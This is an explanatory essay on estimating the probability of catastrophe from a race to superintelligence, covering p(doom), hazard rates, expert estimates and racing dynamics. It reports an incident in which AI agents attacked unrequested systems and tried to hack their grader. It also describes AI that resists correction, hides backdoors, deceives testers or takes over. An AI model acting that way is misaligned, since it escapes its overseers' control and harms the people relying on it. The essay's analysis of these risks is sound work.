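# Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a race to superintelligence

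## The race, the feared outcome and the meaning of a probability

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Many AI researchers and executives think this competition could end in human extinction or in people permanently losing control over their future, and some have estimated the probability. Published estimates run from below 0.01 percent to above 99 percent. They differ partly because people disagree about AI, partly because people use the same name for different questions, and partly because of confusion over what a probability means for something that can happen only once.

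### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They explain that it could follow soon after AGI because an AI that can do AI research could help build a successor that does the research better, and so on in an accelerating cycle called an intelligence explosion. Skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production, but this applies more to how fast the economy would change than to how fast the software would improve.

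Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer stop or correct them. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It includes permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain control over their future. Loss of control and existential catastrophe overlap, but either can happen without the other. Humans could lose control of one group of AI agents and suffer great damage that falls short of an existential catastrophe. A war fought with AI weapons could cause an existential catastrophe even if every weapon stayed under its owner's control.

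AI is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers intended. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behavior that scores well, rather than by writing out goals line by line, so a system may end up pursuing the score itself or something that merely went along with a good score during training. This is a nuisance in a weak system. The worry is greater for strong systems because, whatever a system's goal, money and computing power will usually help it succeed and being switched off will usually prevent it from succeeding. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to gather resources and resist correction, even without malice toward anyone. If it is far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it.

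### The race as it stands

Here, a race is competition in which each developer speeds up, or spends less on safety, for fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI business. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump says the United States is ahead and that he wants to keep it that way. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, also ranked China second in an essay he shared with Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Both men were giving their judgment of who is ahead, without measuring the size of the lead.

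American officials talk about the contest as something to win. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration declares on a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it."

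That phrase has a broader meaning here than it would in a research paper. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that federal agencies are to use the new term, or "SI," in official communications. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The government's race for Super Intelligence is therefore a race in AI of every kind, and the same website offers "SI education" for schoolchildren. The slogan does not prove that Washington has decided to build machines far beyond human ability.

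Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race that everyone could lose. If they are right, the leading competitors are American companies racing one another, and fear of China serves as a reason for not slowing down. An estimate that assumes both superpowers are racing to superintelligence would then describe a situation that may arise but does not yet exist.

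### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "pacing", which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so.

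Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an alarming incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar goals and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's extrapolation, but the incident is a small-scale example of the pattern that the argument about misalignment predicts.

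His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

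Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from studying them. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

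The response was quick. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk among the leaders who voiced support. They also cite an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. That suspicion is a reason to examine the executives' motives, but it does not show whether they are right about the danger.

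Trump refused the next day. According to Superville and Tang, he told reporters in Ireland that unspecified "negative forces" were behind the warnings and were "bringing up things that won't happen." He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics. His main reason for refusing was China, and he said that "whoever wins AI wins." He also argued that winning would help to deal with the risks. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found Congress divided and inactive on AI, so it offered no other route.

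At the end of September, Trump did sign a voluntary accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without restraint, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible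 and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The best-known advocate of slowing down therefore shares one of the fears that drive the race, but disagrees with Trump about how much speed that fear justifies.

### What the number means

A probability is sometimes a frequency. If you spin a roulette wheel ten thousand times, the proportion of spins that land on red is roughly the probability of red on the next spin. Nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe from superintelligence this way, because we have no sample of planets that built it, and if the attempt on this one ends in extinction, we can't run a second trial.

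The probability of such an event has to be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what they know. Betting gives this number a concrete meaning. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10 percent should regard ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A ticket that pays out on extinction is worthless to its holder, but the bet can be reversed so that the pessimist takes money now and repays a larger sum at an agreed date if humanity still exists. If the probability of extinction by that date is 10 percent, receiving $90 now and owing $100 later is a fair bet, ignoring interest.

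Bets can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 10 percent to a catastrophe by a certain date and 95 percent to no catastrophe by then. They would pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens, and 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would lose five cents either way. It is also inconsistent to think human extinction more likely than existential catastrophe, since human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

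Evidence should then change the probability by a definite amount. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If a warning sign is twice as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, seeing it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. The hard part is judging how much more likely the sign is in the first world. Amodei read the Hugging Face incident as a serious warning. Someone who expected harmless accidents of that kind even on the way to a good outcome would hardly change their estimate. Two people can be fully consistent with estimates of 1 percent and 90 percent, so consistency cannot settle which reading of the incident is right.

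Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. This is a sound objection to treating the risk as a physical constant. It is a weaker objection to a probability that expresses a degree of belief, which already includes a guess about what people will do. Such a probability may fall because people take it seriously and act.

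It does mean that one should say which choices the number assumes, and conditional probability is the tool for that. It is the probability of one event given that another happens:

P(catastrophe given a race) = P(catastrophe and a race) ÷ P(a race)

As an invented example, a person imagines 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them, developers race to superintelligence and build it, and 12 of those 60 end in catastrophe. The other 40 avoid catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 12 percent, but the probability of catastrophe given a race to superintelligence is 12 out of 60, or 20 percent.

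The risk also depends on how long the danger lasts. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the risk over the decade is about 18 percent. Adding 2 percent for each year would give 20 percent, which is slightly too high because a disaster can strike in the ninth year only if none struck in the first eight.

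The hazard can change over time. Fudenberg and Koh set it to zero while safety work can handle the most advanced AI, and let it rise as AI gets further ahead of safety work. In their model, the AI that already exists when a pause begins remains risky until safety work catches up. If that took five years at a steady 2 percent a year, and the hazard then dropped to zero, the total risk would be just under 10 percent.

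The term p(doom) informally refers to a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined it in 2009, in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. For years it remained shorthand among the forum's users and some AI researchers. It came into common use in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about the technology. The term specifies no deadline or condition, and people differ over what counts as doom, so the person with the 100 imagined futures could truthfully give a p(doom) of either 12 percent or 20 percent.

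## Stating the event, the deadline and the condition

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed less than two hours later. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts, in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade." Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

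Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most because it has an outcome (the death of every human) and a deadline (ten years). Maxwell (2026) still changed it in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropping the word "over" and adding that the danger applied "without proper safeguards," a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, was only about four years away, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Coxon also gave no probability.

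A complete estimate specifies an outcome, a deadline and a condition. Changing any of these can alter the probability severalfold, even if views about AI stay the same.

### The outcome

An estimate of catastrophe may refer to human extinction, permanent disempowerment, or something looser such as a very bad future. A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), a LessWrong essay, gives an example of the confusion this causes. Alice puts p(doom) at 90 percent, meaning disempowerment, and Bob puts it at 5 percent, meaning extinction. Alice concludes that Bob is relaxed about AI, but he thinks disempowerment is 95 percent likely and considers it an acceptable tradeoff. Their figures make them seem to disagree about what will happen, when they actually disagree about whether it is tolerable.

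In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) begins by limiting the risk to extinction caused by AI. He argues that lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, a thousandth of the world's population. The calculation works only because extinction kills everyone. It couldn't be done for the probability that AI "goes badly," because that phrase doesn't specify how many people would die.

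Dario Amodei's well-known figure is for that looser kind of outcome. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." He gave a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well." These add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so either he was speaking loosely or "really, really badly" includes some fairly ordinary disappointments.

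Two years earlier he had told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong." The rise to 25 percent could mean that he had grown more worried, or just that he had worded the outcome differently. According to Axios, he warned in a January 2026 essay of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage without quick intervention. This is a third outcome, and it adds a condition. Yet in September 2026 Axios was still quoting the 25 percent from the year before.

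### The deadline

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In a headline, his estimate and Hubinger's would both appear as "10 percent," although Hubinger's covers half as many years.

King notes that people who give a p(doom) may have different deadlines in mind, for example that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the future. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. Someone who holds that view would need to plan very differently from someone who gives a 30 percent chance with no deadline.

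A time period in a forecast can also be a deadline for acting rather than for the catastrophe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He adds that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but the deaths could come after that period.

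### The condition

Irving's essay of October 3 reads like an unconditional forecast, but on October 15 he specified on X that his 50 percent estimate was conditional on someone creating superintelligence. The essay argues for pausing AI development. If he thinks a pause might prevent superintelligence, his overall estimate of the risk should be below 50 percent.

*The Problem*, which Bensinger wrote with Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, has a narrower condition. It calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. Bensinger and colleagues also believe that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. A person could fully accept the conditional claim and still give catastrophe a low overall probability if they expected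 methods to improve or governments to step in.

Hardly any published estimates are conditional on a race. One exception is the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that a race to AGI has a more than 90 percent chance of ending in loss of control. Anyone who wants the probability of catastrophe given a race to superintelligence usually has to derive it from answers to other questions.

### Ten people's estimates

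The table gives recent statements by ten people, with quotation marks around their own words. The latest remarks by Hinton, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun come from Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Bengio gave his figure to the Australian broadcaster ABC, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave his in an interview. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Yampolskiy is an AI safety scientist, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs.

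| Person and date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Unstated |
| Irving, October 2026 | "about a 50% chance" | "we all die" | Unstated | Someone creates superintelligence |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction, in Axios' paraphrase | Unstated | Unstated |
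| Hinton, 2024, on his own view alone | "more than 50%" | "the existential threat" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Bengio, July 2023 | "around, like, 20 per cent" | "it turns out catastrophic" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI | People build powerful AI |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | 70–80% | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
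| Yudkowsky and co-authors, August 2025 | "expected outcome" (Yudkowsky's own undated figure is over 95%) | Human extinction | Unstated | Researchers build superintelligence with roughly current methods |
| Yampolskiy, quoted in September 2026 | 99.99% | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| LeCun, quoted in September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (under 0.01% in 2024) | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

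Only Paul Christiano's row states the event, the deadline and the condition. Some of the details missing from other rows are available elsewhere. Yampolskiy, for instance, has given a range of 99.9 to 99.999999 percent for the next hundred years. But people who quote these figures seldom look for such details. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* puts many such estimates on one scale from 0 to 100 percent, with a note that direct comparison calls for caution because conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

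Hinton's two rows differ for another reason. Judging the arguments for himself, he puts the risk above 50 percent, but he lowers that to 10 to 20 percent because other well-informed people are less worried. Both figures are legitimate, but someone averaging many experts' estimates should prefer the experts' own views, because averaging figures that already allow for other people's opinions would count those opinions twice. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess."

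Differences in the question being answered can explain much of the spread between estimates of about 10 and 50 percent, as simple arithmetic will show. They can't plausibly explain the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who disagree about AI itself.

### Converting between deadlines

If the hazard rate is constant, a risk p over n years corresponds to a yearly hazard of

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The bottom of Hubinger's range is a 10 percent risk over ten years, which leaves a 0.9 chance of surviving all ten. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 percent. At that rate, the chance of surviving the roughly 74 years from late 2026 to 2100 is 0.9895 to the 74th power, or about 0.46, so the risk by 2100 is about 54 percent.

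The same method makes other figures comparable. Hinton's 10 percent over 20 years is a hazard of about 0.53 percent a year, half of Hubinger's minimum. That minimum gives a probability of about 4 percent by the end of 2030, which is roughly Coxon's deadline.

The hazard is very unlikely to be constant. A hazard that stayed constant forever would eventually make disaster certain, so anyone who gives an undated p(doom) of 20 percent must expect the hazard to fall at some point. It may rise in the near term. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. Most of his 10 percent therefore presumably belongs to the later years of the decade, and 4 percent by 2030 is probably too high an estimate for him.

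The extension to 2100 fails badly if the danger lies in one transition. On this view, either the first superintelligence is safe and helps keep its successors safe, or humans lose control for good. Suppose Carol is sure that the transition will happen within ten years and gives it a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction. The danger ends with the transition, so her estimate of the risk by 2100 is still 10 percent.

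Suppose Dan gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 90 percent chance by 2100. He thinks whenever it arrives, it has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction soon afterward. His ten-year risk of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 10 percent, but his risk by 2100 is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Carol and Dan would give the same answer to Hubinger's question, and the constant-hazard figure of 54 percent is wrong for both. A ten-year estimate by itself sets only a minimum for the risk by 2100.

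It helps when someone gives figures for two deadlines. In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12 percent and the probability of extinction by 2050 at at least 9 percent. If both figures are about AI, extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three quarters of his p(doom). Some people with a much higher p(doom) think that share is far too large, because they expect many bad futures in which humans survive, and they could not have spotted this disagreement from the 12 percent alone.

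### Converting between conditions

The overall risk from superintelligence is the chance that someone builds it, multiplied by the risk if they do:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence)

Both probabilities on the right need the same deadline. The formula leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI could cause, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. To include them, one adds the chance that nobody builds superintelligence multiplied by the risk of catastrophe in that case.

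Someone who agreed with Irving's 50 percent and put the chance of superintelligence at 60 percent would estimate the overall risk at 30 percent.

Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate shows what can go wrong in the other direction, when someone tries to rebuild an overall figure from its parts. He reached his 20 percent from several inputs. One was a 50 percent probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. Another was a probability of more than 50 percent that AI, or humans using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second input assumes that the first has happened, multiplying them gives

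0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25

That is above his 20 percent. Allowing for human-level AI that arrives after the decade would only push the figure up.

The most likely explanation is that the calculation omits the probability that turning AI against humanity at scale would end in catastrophe. Such an attack might fail or do limited damage. If the second input were exactly 50 percent, and 80 percent of such attacks ended in catastrophe, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20 percent. The 80 percent is a guess chosen to produce that result, and Bengio may instead have been rounding in conversation. His inputs also concerned human-level AI, so their product would not give the risk from superintelligence even if it matched his estimate.

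### Christiano's separate answers

Paul Christiano formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. In April 2023 he split the question about p(doom) into different versions and published a probability for each. In his answers, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete.

| What happens | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that don't share human values come to govern the world (takeover) | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from later AI that AI builds |
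| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The three main figures overlap, so adding them would count some futures twice. The 22 percent already includes the 11 percent in which a takeover kills most people, so only the other 9 percent in which most people die is added to reach the 46 percent.

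Any of the three estimates could be called Christiano's p(doom). A newspaper headline in May 2023 reported that he saw a 50 percent chance of "doom," but left out his belief that most people would survive in most of the ruined futures. He told readers to treat his estimates as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50 percent one day, 66 percent the next and 33 percent the day after.

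Readers still found gaps in Christiano's estimates, but these were easy to fix because he had already separated the questions. When one reader asked whether "dying" meant everyone, he answered that he had meant more than half of humanity, so his 20 percent is not quite a probability of extinction. He had also given no deadline for his takeover figure. When another reader asked, he explained that nearly all of that probability fell within ten years of powerful AI.

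His statements in September 2026 are more alarming and less exact. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." According to Axios, he also wrote that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment." Neither statement includes a number, so they don't show how far he has moved from his 22 percent estimate for a takeover.

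### Whether the term is too ambiguous to use

King thinks that people who want to reduce the risk should stop saying p(doom), first because the term is ambiguous. People who disagree about p(doom) could be disagreeing about whether today's kind of language model can lead to AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether superintelligence is hard to align, and they talk past one another when they don't say which question they are answering. He also thinks that percentages strike most listeners as made up, and that the term has come to mark its users as members of a subculture, which makes the concern easier to mock.

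Defenders of the term reply that anyone can define it as they answer, and that alternatives such as "I'm worried about AI" are no clearer. That phrase could mean almost anything, but its vagueness is obvious. A percentage sounds exact, so two people can compare theirs without noticing that they are discussing different events.

A better defense of p(doom) is that it works tolerably well for identifying large disagreements. Someone who says 0.1 percent and someone who says 90 percent almost certainly disagree about AI, whichever definition they use, and will probably want different policies. The host of one debate show, who asks every guest for a p(doom), found that over a third would not give an answer between 10 and 90 percent. The term doesn't work for comparing 10 percent with 25 percent, because a different deadline or outcome could easily produce that gap.

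Hubinger's post had over 40 million views within two days, and the percentage was a large part of the news. That counts against King's claim that p(doom) is "an extremely ineffective rhetorical tactic." But it was unclear what the number meant. Axios noted that inside a lab 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

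King's own advice, when talking to people who understand probability, is to describe exactly which possible events one is talking about. An estimate that does so could take this form:

> As of [date], I put the probability that [outcome] happens by [deadline], given that [condition], at [number or range]. I put the probability of the condition itself at [number]. These are my estimates [before or after] adjusting for other people's.

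Here is an example with invented numbers: "As of December 2026, I give a probability of 15 percent that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2050, given that developers race to superintelligence and one of them builds it by 2040. I give that condition a probability of 60 percent. These are my views before allowing for other people's estimates." Such a race therefore contributes 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 percentage points, to this person's overall risk by 2050. Someone giving an unconditional estimate should leave out the second sentence and replace the condition with "whatever people do about AI" rather than delete it, because a reader can't tell whether a missing condition was deliberate.

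## Why racing might raise the risk, and why it might not

A race could make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to make AI safe, by letting the least careful developer set the pace, or by keeping warnings secret. It could also push people to hand important decisions to AI, encourage the theft of powerful models, or lead to war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races risks losing, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI itself. The first two were also dangers in earlier arms races, but the third is new.

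Other people think that racing would reduce the risk, or at least that slowing down wouldn't reduce it. They argue that a careful country needs a lead, that a rival's victory would be worse, that customers want reliable AI, or that a delay would only make later progress more sudden.

### Less safety work at each step

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a race that doubles the speed of AI development. A stronger model then replaces each model twice as soon, so researchers have half as long to study each one and to use it as an assistant in their safety work. They will therefore have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

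This holds only if safety work doesn't speed up as well. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 20 of them working on safety, and takes 12 months to reach the next level. It does 240 researcher-months of safety work in that time. If a race cuts the time to six months and those 20 people carry on as before, the total falls to 120. But if the developer gets the extra speed by doubling its staff, and keeps a fifth of them on safety, 40 people work for six months and the total is 240 again.

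Racing therefore reduces safety work per step if the share of effort that goes to safety falls, or if extra people can't make up for lost time. Both seem likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that fierce competition is a reason to put people and AI to work on capabilities rather than safety. Some precautions also take time however many people work on them. For example, doubling the size of a legislature doesn't make it pass laws twice as fast. Nor would solving alignment by itself stop terrorists from obtaining powerful AI or produce an agreement between the United States and China.

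Racing can also make safety work less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is less capable than the most capable AI it could handle safely. Tests can show that the developer is close to that limit, but this only helps if it is able to stop, so a company that feels it must keep going whatever the results gains little from testing.

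One objection is that safety research needs strong AI. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the research themselves. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. The objection is a good reason to want capable AI before trying to solve the hardest problems, but a slower developer would eventually have the same AI and could study it for longer. Going slowly wastes time only if researchers quickly learn all they can from each generation of AI.

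Another objection is that a delay could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years, while the world's stock of chips doubles each year. When the ban ends, developers have four times as much computing power and could skip the intermediate models in which researchers might have noticed problems. Better algorithms would add to the jump.

The size of this effect depends on the kind of delay. A limit on the number of chips, or a rule that lets developers scale up only in small steps, would leave less unused capacity than a complete ban on large training runs. Racing also attracts money for chip factories, so there might be fewer chips with less racing. The objection is strongest against a temporary ban that ends suddenly.

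### Whether customers reward safety

Competition between companies might also improve safety, because customers want AI that follows instructions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *Superalignment*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Before ChatGPT, language models were capable but usually answered with a jumble of internet-like text. Safety researchers invented a method of training them on human ratings of their answers, which made the models useful enough to sell.

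Aschenbrenner also explains why this may not last. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a hidden way in for attackers. Neither raters nor customers can penalize a flaw they don't notice. Commercial pressure should therefore be most effective against obvious, frequent failures, and least effective against an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

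Aircraft makers have strong commercial reasons to care about safety, but competition still contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Boeing hurried to match a new, more efficient Airbus, and faulty flight-control software on the MAX led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane until Boeing fixed it, and the company lost billions of dollars. The punishment for unsafe products usually comes after the accident, which would be too late if the accident were an existential catastrophe.

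### The least careful developer

When several developers can each build a dangerous system, the most reckless or optimistic of them may decide what happens to everyone. Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse," the tendency for a harmful action to go ahead when any member of a group can take it alone.

In a hypothetical race, five developers each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead with a dangerous system. If all five rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 10 percent. Real races probably fall between these two cases, because developers use similar methods but differ in how much they want to believe a favorable result.

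This danger exists even without a race, but a race adds to it by giving cautious developers a reason to trust weak evidence of safety, since waiting for better evidence means falling behind. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably far fewer than 72 have the money and chips to reach superintelligence first, but that number could grow if powerful AI becomes cheaper to build.

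Having many developers can also help. If one of them finds a reliable way to align AI and publishes it, the others have good reason to use it, because nobody wants to lose control of their own system. How much this helps depends on how much time and money the method takes. Developers will readily adopt one that requires neither, but a racing developer may refuse one that adds six months.

### What has happened to safety practice

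The clearest evidence that competition affects safety rules is a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company tests for severe risks and guards against them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's.

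The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported, but its conditions limit how far a company can lower its safety standards. A company may lower them in response to a careless rival, but it must stay safer than that rival. Two companies that followed this rule could not drive each other into a race to the bottom. A newcomer without the rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own, which is again the problem of the least careful developer.

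The same update tightened some rules and loosened others. OpenAI now requires safeguards during the development of its most dangerous category of system, as well as before release. It also removed mass persuasion by AI from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. These changes don't show that OpenAI has ever used the clause about rivals. The company has since called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

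The evidence about testing time is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If the reports are right, competition is an obvious explanation, but not the only one. OpenAI said it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and is automating more of its tests. A quick check of a small update may be as thorough as a long review of a new model. We would need to know which tests the company skipped, and what they might have found, to tell whether safety suffered.

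Critics also complain that AI companies devote too few resources to safety. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not kept the promise. Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the team, wrote that year that no lab had shown much willingness "to make any costly tradeoffs to get safety right." His complaint deserves some weight because he wants the United States to win the race and opposes an AI pause, so he had little reason to make American companies look reckless. But it was a general judgment by one former employee, and it is more than two years old.

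Competition affects arguments about regulation. OpenAI has opposed certain rules, including some on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. In September 2026, Trump gave the same reason for refusing to slow down. But the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace that month, so rivalry does not stop companies from supporting restraint in public, though a company gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by delaying a product.

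Most of this evidence suggests that competition weakens safeguards. It cannot show how much competition raises the risk of catastrophe, which depends on how much more safety work companies would have done without rivals and how much danger that extra work would have removed. A company's framework and some press reports about testing don't measure either.

### Secrecy and theft

A developer that notices something alarming, such as an AI that deceives its testers, may keep quiet because the news would help competitors or invite regulation. A competitor that never hears about it may then repeat the mistake with a stronger system. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage this kind of secrecy, make public debate harder, and hinder joint safety research by the United States and China.

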